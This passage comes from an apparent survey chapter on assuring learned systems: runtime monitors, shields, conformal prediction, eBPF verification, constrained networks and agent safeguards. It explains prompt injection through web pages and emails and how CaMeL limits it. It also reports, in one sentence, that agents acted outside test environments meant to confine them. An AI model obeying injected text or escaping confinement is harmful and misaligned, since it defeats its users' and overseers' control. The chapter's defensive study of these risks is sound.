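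Safety standards normally prohibit such use of an unverified component. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds in the new design if lane detection works and neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. If both detectors fail at once, neither Perception Simplex nor the new design guarantees safety, but the new design is riskier. Suppose a lane fault causes a driving fault with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5, and a lane fault misleads the monitor with probability 0.5. If both faults are present, the probability of a driving fault is 0.55 with no monitor, 0.1 with Perception Simplex and 0.325 with the new design. Both detectors also use the same sensor data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly affect them together.

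Even a perfect safety monitor can prevent a vehicle from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrates on collisions and local manoeuvres. Its monitor also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints after a command, within budget and without entering restricted areas.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

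A learning controller tries out actions to discover which ones earn a reward, and some of those actions may be dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018 to restrict it with a *shield*, a monitor that a computer constructs automatically from a specification and a finite model of the surroundings. The construction treats the surroundings as an opponent:

1. Start with all states that don't violate the specification.
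2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set.

The result is a recoverable set for a finite model. The shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it.

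One of the paper's tests involves a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. If a 100-litre tank can gain up to 2 litres per step while its valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three steps, then opening it at 95 litres could cause an overflow on the third step, though not before. The shield therefore lets the learner open the valve only at 94 litres or below. The shield applies during training as well as afterwards, so the learner doesn't have to cause an overflow to discover this limit.

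In a random environment, every action may carry some risk. Jansen and colleagues (2020) therefore developed shields that block an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. This keeps the learner from getting stuck but no longer rules out all violations.

All of these shields are only as reliable as the model. In 2025, Feng and colleagues introduced *adaptive shields*, which become more permissive as the system gathers information about its surroundings, with a statistical guarantee for what it infers. Cao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) that this method still requires an expert to specify the system's dynamics and someone to verify a fallback policy.

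### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When there is no model good enough to compute a recoverable set, a monitor can instead look for signs that the learned component is likely to be wrong. An *out-of-distribution detector* raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. A simple version uses the network's confidence, while others measure how far the network's internal values are from those for training examples.

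Such a detector measures unfamiliarity, which isn't the same as danger. Suppose the training data for the controller with g = 0.4 covered x from 0 to 1. A perfect detector would raise an alarm at 1.1, early enough for the fallback to act. But if the training data covered x from 0 to 3, the detector would raise no alarm as the same controller took the system past 2.

Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on small photos of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The model assigned higher probabilities to photos of house numbers than to the kinds of photo it was trained on.

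In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied when a reliable detector can be learned. In their setting, the training examples are all familiar, but the detector later receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs mixed in unknown proportions. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as we like to the best detector in its class for every mixture under consideration.

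They proved that this is impossible in several situations, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, suppose normal sensor readings lie between 0 and 1 and faulty ones between 0.8 and 1.8. The best detector accepts readings between 0.8 and 1 if faults are rare and rejects them if faults are common. The training data contain only normal readings, so they are the same in both cases, and no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

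Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the set of possible inputs is finite, and the class of detectors is rich enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so learnability in this sense doesn't mean that a realistic amount of data is enough.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose an alarm threshold with a known error rate. It needs a score that is larger when the learned component does worse, such as the number of metres by which a car overestimates the distance to an obstacle. The developer computes this score for n calibration cases outside the training data. For an error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration scores and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest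 score.

The score for a new case is guaranteed to be at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the car can treat every obstacle as 1.2 metres closer than it appears, and it will then overestimate the distance in at most 10% of cases.

This works for any learned component and any distribution of scores if the calibration scores and the new score are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent samples from one unchanging source meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten highest.

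The probability is an average, which conceals a good deal:

- It averages over calibration sets. With 99 scores, the actual success rate for a particular calibration set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.
- It averages over situations. If one drive in ten takes place at night, a car could be right on every day drive and wrong on every night drive and still meet the guarantee.
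- It covers one new case. With a 10% error rate per camera frame, errors could occur somewhere in every sequence of ten frames. Successive frames are also too closely related to be exchangeable. Developers can avoid both problems by using the largest error in each complete drive as a single score.

A conformal threshold with a very small error rate requires a very large calibration set. An error rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 scores, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures in commercial aviation. A conformal threshold with an error rate of one in a billion would require at least 999,999,999 scores.

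Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because new cases no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the scores follow an exponential distribution and fog doubles them, a threshold that was exceeded 10% of the time will be exceeded about 32% of the time, and the procedure gives no warning. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, raises the threshold after each error and lowers it after each success. This brings the long-run error rate close to the target however the data change, but many errors can still occur together just after a shift. The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction, which a car may never receive.

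### Learned models of risk

A monitor can also learn a model of how its surroundings behave and use it to estimate the risk of a violation in the near future. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an aircraft that must decide whether to land while vehicles move near the runway. The cameras give only noisy information about where the vehicles are. A *hidden Markov model* represents this situation with a set of possible states, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state.

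An ordinary model estimates transition probabilities from how often each transition occurs in the data, which is unreliable for rare situations. Skurka and colleagues give each probability an interval instead, and their monitor reports the highest risk consistent with all the intervals. Suppose an interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99, and this starting guess counts as much as ten observations. If a vehicle enters the runway in 20 of 100 recorded cases, the interval shrinks to about 0.18 to 0.27, but if it does so in 1 of 5 cases, the interval is about 0.07 to 0.73. The observed frequency is 20% both times, but the smaller sample leaves a wider interval, so the monitor's risk calculation can use a probability as high as 73%. The method then collects more data about the situations with the widest range of estimated risk.

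In a simulation of one robot avoiding another, a monitor with ordinary probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it, which is the safer mistake. On a larger version of this test, the interval monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary one. Both did better than a conformal monitor, but Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor results to the fact that it was designed for systems without randomness, so those results are weak evidence about conformal prediction in general.

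The interval monitor is guaranteed not to underestimate the risk only if the true system is one that the intervals allow. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data increase without limit, but they may not contain those probabilities at any given time. The list of states must also be right. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables from the learner in a simple board game, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On their largest benchmarks, every method's estimates were far from the correct values.

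### Testing a safety certificate during operation

The barrier functions described earlier prove safety if their conditions are verified everywhere. Cao and colleagues study barriers that are learned from data and not fully verified. For a system with random disturbances, their barrier B must never be negative, must be at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at x₀ leaves the safe set with probability at most B(x₀).

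The condition on the average can fail because the training data were incomplete or because the surroundings have changed. The monitor tests it as though betting against it:

1. Start with a capital M of 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1/B, using only past observations.
3. After the step, multiply M by 1 + λ times the change in B.
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 1/α.

For instance, if B is 0.1 and λ is 5, a rise of 0.04 in B multiplies M by 1.2, and a fall of 0.04 multiplies it by 0.8. If the barrier is valid, no choice of stakes makes M grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. This limit applies to the whole run, so the monitor can check M after every step. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*. An ordinary 5% test repeated at every step would produce false alarms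 in far more than 5% of runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't cover missed violations. If the monitor always bets the largest stake, 1/B, then M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.1 and the system leaves the safe set at B = 1, M has reached only 10, too low to raise an alarm. A silent monitor therefore doesn't prove that the barrier is valid or that the system is safe.

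Cao and colleagues report both alarms in safe runs and violations that the monitor failed to prevent. When they disturbed one system so that its barrier was no longer valid, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although the system never left the safe set. In another system with an invalid barrier, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping the system at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so more than half of the runs that would have become unsafe still did.

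They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large neural network that takes images and instructions as input. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When alarms were used to stop the arm, that number fell to 19. This test used a threshold that is lower at the start of a run, which weakens the guarantee and, with α = 10%, allows false alarms in up to about 27% of runs. With the constant threshold, which keeps the limit at 10%, the arm still left the workspace in 40 runs. Some faults took it out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. The number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10, since stopping the arm doesn't repair the fault.

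### Rules for language-model agents

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a Simplex-style monitor and a verified fallback around systems that contain large language or vision models. It is a research agenda, so it gives no measured results for the whole design. Simpler monitors already exist for software agents, which act by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line.

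AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, is a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever the agent is about to run a command, check whether the command would delete files outside the project folder, and ask the user for approval if it would. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider.

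The conditions are ordinary code, so a rule can express anything a program can compute from the events so far. Like other monitors, a rule can't ensure that the agent eventually finishes its task. "Do nothing harmful" is too vague to be a rule unless somebody supplies a program that recognises harm. Rules could also refer to a model's chain of thought, the text it generates before acting, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that this text was less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra.

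Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, all traffic violations in driving scenarios, and unsafe executions in over 90% of tests with coding agents. The checks took milliseconds, much less time than a language model needs to choose an action. These rates apply to known hazards that someone had written rules for.

Writing the rules is a larger burden, so the team also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, generate them. In the household tasks, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions. If misses were independent, the rules would block all of an agent's ten attempted hazardous actions only about 3% of the time. The generated rules identified 87% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

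Code is difficult to screen by its text because the same effect can be written in many ways. A rule that looks for the usual delete command misses a script that deletes files through a library function. A monitor that intercepts the script's requests to the operating system can block the deletion however the script is written.

Rules that check one action at a time may also intervene too late. In a 2025 follow-up paper, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues described Pro2Guard, which learns a Markov model from records of an agent's past behaviour and intervenes when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. With low thresholds, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks. A milder response, in which the model reconsiders its plan, let the agent complete up to 80.4% of tasks. Like the monitors of Skurka and colleagues, Pro2Guard depends on the recorded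 behaviour being representative, and a new model or tool can change how the agent behaves.

Stopping a software agent can itself do harm. If an agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, a rule that stops it then leaves the customer without the money. The developer has to work out when the agent can stop safely, or provide a way to undo what it has done, just as the fallback in the running example needed its own proof.

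## Restricting the system so that it can be verified

A monitor has to handle whatever the system attempts, but developers can make verification easier by restricting what the system can attempt. They give up some of its behaviours, including safe and useful ones, so that they can prove the rest safe. They can restrict the program, the model that training produces, or the actions the finished system can take.

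### Loops that must end

In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for safety-critical code. One forbids recursion, where a function calls itself. Another requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions that a checking tool can easily confirm. Under this rule, a loop that follows a chain of records through memory needs an explicit counter, because a corrupted chain could lead back to its beginning. Holzmann exempts loops that are meant to run forever, such as the one that schedules a computer's tasks.

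A fixed limit can still be too large to be useful. If three nested loops each repeat 1,000 times, the innermost instructions run a billion times.

A *total* language builds the restriction into the language itself, so that every program ends on every input. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied a simple one in 1967. Its only loops are ones whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. This is enough for almost any calculation people need in practice, but a total language of this kind can't express its own interpreter, a program that runs any other program in the language. To see why, number all the programs and suppose that E is such an interpreter, so that E(p, n) is the result of running program p on input n. The language then also contains the program D(n) = E(n, n) + 1. If D is program number d, then

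D(d) = E(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1,

which is impossible.

Meyer and Ritchie's language doesn't make safety decidable either, because it can express the earlier program that reads r strokes and runs A for r steps.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux applies this kind of restriction to code that its own developers didn't write. *eBPF* lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic or record events. A faulty program there can crash the machine, so a verifier checks each program first, and the kernel accepts only those the verifier can prove safe.

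The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes two steps. The first checks the program's structure and rejects, for instance, programs with instructions that can never run. The second follows every possible path and simulates each instruction, which is a form of abstract interpretation. In an example from *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), a value lies between 5 and 15. On the path where a check has shown that the value is greater than 10, the verifier narrows the interval to [11, 15].

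According to Alden (2025), in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*, the Linux kernel's BPF verifier can't solve the halting problem, so it assumes that a program will run too long unless the verifier can prove otherwise. It also stops after processing a million instructions. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier rejected every program with a loop until Linux 5.3. It now accepts loops that it can show will end, but it has to check each repetition, so a loop that runs 100 times, with 20 instructions and a few branches inside, uses a few thousand instructions of the limit. Programs from users without special privileges can contain at most 4,096 instructions, according to *SafeBPF* (2024).

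### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records, one after the other, in 800 bytes of memory. The first takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800, and the program limits the second to 800 − n bytes, so the second ends at byte n + (800 − n) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. Adding them gives [0, 1600], so the verifier can't rule out a write past the end of the memory. Intervals failed in the same way on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

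Developers then have to rewrite a correct program. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to satisfy the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe every time. In 27 cases, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22, they changed the source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow. BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, needed only two eBPF programs by design, but its developers had to divide it into seven. Jia and colleagues found the 72 changes by searching for keywords, so their study doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

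Whether the eBPF verifier accepts a program can depend on compiler settings. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) contains a tiny correct program that the verifier rejects for an invalid memory access when the program is compiled without optimisations.

One remedy is to let the user supply a proof. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposes a change to Linux in which the kernel requests a proof when its own analysis fails. The kernel generates a formula stating that the program reaches the suspicious instruction and that the instruction is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel searches for a proof that the formula is contradictory, and the kernel only has to check that proof. For the 800-byte example, the proof is 33 steps and 852 bytes long, and its central step is that n + (800 − n) = 800. Cai and colleagues report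 that this approach and a similar one have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

### Unsafe programs that get through

The proof checker becomes another program that everyone has to trust. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker Sun proposed. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. Of 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted every one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. But Keel still relies on the kernel's verifier to write the formula correctly.

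That verifier has bugs of its own. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), any logical error in the verifier can let unsafe programs into the kernel, and its size and frequent changes make it increasingly difficult to keep correct. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities and placed 520 of them (19%) in the verifier, though not all of these would let an unsafe program through. Another 1,851 (67%) were in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions and data structures that accepted programs use, so even a perfect verifier would leave most of the vulnerabilities in place. The figures mainly reflect the vulnerabilities that the kernel's maintainers noticed and fixed, since 88% of the cases come from records of their repairs.

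A program can also be harmful without breaking any rule the verifier checks. *Heimdall* (2026), a paper on a tool that translates eBPF programs into Rust, reports nine bugs in real programs that the verifier accepts. The worst copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary programs for each filename it handled. The verifier had checked that the destination was large enough, but it could not determine where the filename ended.

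Jia and colleagues propose restricting the language instead of analysing the finished program. In their system, Rex, people write kernel programs in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Rex checks the rest at run time, for example with a timer that stops programs that run too long. With Rex, BMC's developers would no longer have to split their program, but the kernel's safety would depend on the Rust compiler.

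### Networks with built-in guarantees

Developers can also restrict a neural network so that a property holds for any weights that training might produce.

A *monotone* network never lowers its output when an input rises. A lender might want this so that a higher income never reduces an applicant's credit score. One way to guarantee it is to use only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. The network is then very easy to analyse. If each input can vary within an interval, the output is lowest when all inputs are at their lower ends and highest when all are at their upper ends. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact range, even for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

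The restriction excludes more than it needs to. A ReLU network without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, so it can't compute the smaller of x and 1, even though that function never decreases. Researchers have designed other monotone networks that avoid this problem, but no monotone network can represent a relationship that goes up and then down, such as the effect of room temperature on comfort.

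When the input to a *Lipschitz* network changes, the output changes by at most L times as much, where L is a fixed limit. The limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a limit of 1.5 each have a combined limit of about 58, while ten layers with a limit of 1 have a combined limit of 1. If every score of an image classifier has a limit of 1 and the highest score leads by 0.6, any change to the image smaller than 0.3 leaves the same score highest, because the lead shrinks by at most twice the size of the change. Proving this for a given image takes one run of the network and one division.

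In principle, a classifier can do the same tasks under a Lipschitz limit, because dividing all its scores by the same number lowers L without changing which score is highest. But this shrinks the lead by the same factor, so the guarantee is no better. It is hard to train a network with both a low L and large leads, and developers who try usually lose some accuracy, as they do with certified training.

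### Decision trees

A *decision tree* chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether x is greater than 0.5. Each path through the tree covers one region of inputs and ends in one fixed action. A verifier can check these regions one at a time, whereas a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural policy and gives extra weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. On the video game Pong, a tree with fewer than a thousand nodes matched the network's perfect score. But the tree's input was a few numbers describing positions and movements in the game instead of the raw image, which is much harder for a tree to use.

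A tree with one question can keep the running example safe. Suppose it applies no correction when x is at most 0.5, and a correction of 0.6 otherwise. Two calculations cover every case:

- for x from 0 to 0.5, the next state is 1.5x, which is between 0 and 0.75;
- for x above 0.5 and up to 1, the next state is 1.5x − 0.6, which is between 0.15 and 0.9.

The interval from 0 to 1 is therefore an inductive invariant, and the system is safe forever. But the tree performs worse than the network with g = 0.6, which brings x steadily closer to 0. Under the tree, a start at 0.4 leads to 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.675 and so on. The machine never settles, because the tree does not correct small drifts until they have grown. Adding questions to the tree would reduce the oscillation but create more regions to check.

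### Transformer programs

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Its programs read a string of symbols and count how many positions so far meet some condition. For instance, a program can check that brackets match by counting the opening and closing brackets. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. Researchers conjecture that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks that transformers can learn on short strings and then perform correctly on longer ones.

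*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passes them to an existing checker. The checker can prove that two programs accept the same strings, whatever their length, or produce a string on which they differ. Tools often succeed on programs in this restricted language, although the problem remains undecidable, since no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one string.

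The team also wrote a program that searches for C-RASP programs. In one experiment, the search had to find a simpler program and prove it equivalent to a given one. It succeeded within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 simple test languages. In a harder experiment, the search had to find a program that fit a set of examples and provably obeyed a partial specification, and it succeeded for 11 of the 18.

C-RASP can't express some very easy tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. The best program the search found was right on about 83% of the examples. Ordinary transformers didn't do much better. One that the team trained on this task reached 85% on strings of up to 50 symbols but only 54%, close to guessing, on strings of 101 to 150. In this case, the restriction gives up little that an ordinary transformer could do reliably. However, the search builds the verified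 programs directly from examples, as replacements for a transformer, so verifying them proves nothing about a transformer that somebody has already trained. Nobody has found a C-RASP program that could replace a large language model.

### Building AI from aligned parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, the paper proposes that developers start with a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Developers would also force every system to halt. The infinitely many systems that can be built this way would all be aligned by construction.

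The argument is valid, but it requires operations that preserve alignment, and Melo and colleagues assume these exist without showing that any useful ones do. Even running one aligned model after another can fail to preserve alignment. Suppose a judge approves an output if it differs from the input by at most 1. A model that adds 1 to its input is aligned by this standard, but running two such models in a row adds 2, so the combination is not aligned. Melo and colleagues themselves describe how someone could misuse an aligned model by translating a forbidden request into one the model accepts and then translating the answer back, even though each step may be harmless on its own.

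Halting is easier to preserve when programs are combined. If two programs always halt, running one after the other also always halts, but an agent that runs them in a loop still needs a step limit.

Halting doesn't make a system safe, though, since a program could fire missiles and then halt. Melo and colleagues concede that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't ensure that the system is aligned. For a physical system, halting can itself be dangerous, as the running example showed.

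Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of possibilities to about 2⁸⁰, instead of 2 to the power of a million, to make checking feasible. This would still take about 38 years with a million processors that each checked a billion possibilities per second.

They also propose giving a system an incentive to stop by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time. If the reward never exceeds 100 and the penalty after t seconds is e^(0.1t), running for longer than about 46 seconds always gives a negative total. This works only if the reward has an upper limit and the system maximises the total. The second condition raises the inner alignment question that the proposal was meant to avoid, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given. A step counter that cuts the system off doesn't depend on the system's objective.

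The most practical part of the proposal is a filter. The system runs the model, passes the output to the judge, and replaces it with a harmless default if the judge rejects it. This works for any model that halts, without any analysis of its weights, as long as the judge is correct and always gives an answer, and every input has a suitable default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

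### Limiting the controller's output

In the running example, the judge can be a single inequality. Suppose a small piece of code forces the correction u to lie between 0.5x and 1.5x. If the network's output is below this range, the code raises it to 0.5x, and if it is above, the code lowers it to 1.5x. The next state is 1.5x − u, so for any x that isn't negative,

0 ≤ x_next ≤ x.

Since x starts between 0 and 1, it stays there forever. One line of algebra proves this for every network, including one with billions of weights. The proof would also hold for an arbitrary program in place of the network, provided that the code applies a correction in the range, such as u = x, whenever the program fails to answer in time.

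The limit has no effect on the network with g = 0.6, whose corrections already lie in the range. With g = 0.4, it raises every correction from 0.4x to 0.5x, so x stays where it started. The system is now safe, but the machine never returns to its proper position. The limit also leaves no margin for error, because if the sensor reads x slightly too low, the correction is less than half the true value and x grows. Raising the lower limit to 0.53x would allow for readings up to 5% too low.

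The restriction also excludes many safe actions. Suppose the machine sometimes has to move from 0.3 to 0.8 to do its job. Both positions are safe, but the machine can't make the move because x can no longer increase. A looser rule would require only that u be at least 1.5x − 1.6, which keeps x at or below 1.6. The machine could then move from 0.3 to any position up to 1.6. This limit comes from the earlier calculation of the recoverable set and depends on the equipment being able to apply a correction of 0.8. A developer who knows more about the system can therefore exclude fewer safe actions.

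### Allow-lists, operating domains and isolation

For systems with many kinds of action, developers can write an *allow-list*, which names the permitted actions and blocks everything else. If they forget to list a useful action, the system can't take it, whereas a dangerous action missing from a list of forbidden actions would still be allowed.

An allow-list is only as restrictive as its most powerful entry. If it includes a code interpreter, the agent can do anything the interpreter has permission to do. Actions that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that may read private files and send email can leak the files.

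An *operating domain* restricts the conditions under which the system may run. The car in the earlier braking example needed 56 metres to stop. A shuttle bus with the same brakes and a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour needs less than 5 metres, so its sensors must work reliably over a much shorter distance. However, the operator cannot use the bus on routes that require higher speeds.

*Isolation* cuts the system off from anything it could harm, so the proof is about the barrier instead of the program. But the restriction works only as well as it is implemented, and several developers reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside test environments meant to confine them. Isolation also limits how much useful work an agent can do, because it can't affect anything outside the barrier.

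### Separating instructions from data

In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker puts text that looks like an instruction into a web page or email that an agent may read. A language model receives its user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of symbols, and nothing in its architecture guarantees that it will obey only the user.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts what such text can influence. It works as follows:

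1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a second language model extracts it. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, for example that a private document may go only to people who already have access to it.

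Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. Text hidden in the meeting notes can't add a new step, because the first model wrote the program without access to the notes. The text might still cause the second model to return an attacker's address, in which case the policy check should block the email.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents that use email, calendars, banking and similar tools. An agent without this protection completed 84%. Some of this gap follows directly from CaMeL's design. For example, if the user says "do whatever the email asks", the first model can't write the program in advance, because the instructions are in the untrusted text.

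The guarantee extends only to what the policies cover, and people have to write the policies. An attacker can also still mislead the user, because the agent may repeat false information from a web page in its summary without making any forbidden tool call.

### Whether restriction defeats the purpose of learning

People train neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so one might expect that any restriction strong enough to permit a proof would also remove the abilities that made learning attractive. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* generalizes this argument, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI system expressive enough for artificial general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

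The objection partly applies to restrictions on the program or the model. Decision trees work poorly on raw images, C-RASP programs so far handle only toy languages, and the certified image classifiers described earlier are less accurate than ordinary ones. If general intelligence requires the ability to run arbitrary programs, developers can't build it in a total language.

It is much weaker against restrictions on actions, because they do not change the computation. The proof for the running example with limited corrections does not involve the network, so it holds even if the network's behaviour is unpredictable. CaMeL likewise uses ordinary language models, with all their abilities, and restricts only how their outputs can lead to tool calls.

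Limiting a system's actions reduces its usefulness less when somebody can describe the safe actions without solving the task itself. For a chess program, the rules of the game are such a description. A filter that blocks illegal moves takes a few hundred lines of code and doesn't weaken the program's play. For a system that answers medical questions, a filter would have to recognise harmful advice, which takes much of the same knowledge as giving good advice. Developers could instead restrict the system to answers that doctors have approved in advance, but a search engine could retrieve those, so there would be little reason to use a language model.

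## The specification and the model of the world

The difficulty of defining harmful advice affects all four methods, because each checks a system against a formal specification. Most of them also rely on a model of the system's surroundings. A system with a correct proof can still be unsafe if the specification leaves out something important or the model doesn't match the world.

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in rain and a crosswind. Thrust reversers are dangerous in flight, so the software released them only when both main landing gear legs carried weight. The aircraft touched down on one leg, and the other took about nine more seconds to reach the ground. The aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. A verifier would have approved the software because it met its specification, but the specification mistakenly defined "on the ground" as "weight on both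 legs".

### A rule for avoiding collisions

The ACAS Xu networks replace a very large table that listed the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds. Each of the 45 networks receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a network outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

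"Do not turn towards the intruder" is easy to express in these terms. One property that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, about 11 to 23 degrees to the left and on nearly the opposite heading, and neither aircraft is faster than 400 feet per second. In that situation, the score for "strong right" must be the lowest. Every term in this rule is an input or an output of the network, so a verifier can check it directly.

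Even so, the rule doesn't apply to an intruder 450 feet away. Another property covers an intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, when the two aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. It requires only that the advice not be "clear of conflict". At that speed the aircraft will pass or collide within a second, so proving this property gives little assurance of safety.

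Engineers could instead require the network to agree with the original table everywhere. That specification would be more complete, but it would include any bad advice in the table.

### Pedestrians and pixels

"Recognise pedestrians" has no such translation into pixel values, just as no formula defines which pictures show a dog. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and how they move relative to each other, whereas a vision network receives only an image.

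Researchers therefore verify substitute properties. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses a small object detector, which proposes 845 rectangles for each image. The property holds if, for every small change to the pixels, at least one rectangle still identifies the right object with enough confidence. A detector could pass this test and still report objects that aren't there.

Another approach defines the inputs with a second network. The image generators in VNN-COMP draw a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This covers more varied pictures than a box around one photo. However, developers train the two networks together, and the proof shows only that they agree. If the generator draws every vehicle too small and the estimator has learned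 the same error, the proof still succeeds.

A specification in terms of objects can also be wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

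Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report when it can't identify what its sensors pick up. This helps only if the component can detect its own uncertainty, and they concede that the link between sensor data and concepts is often incomplete in open environments.

### Boxes around sentences

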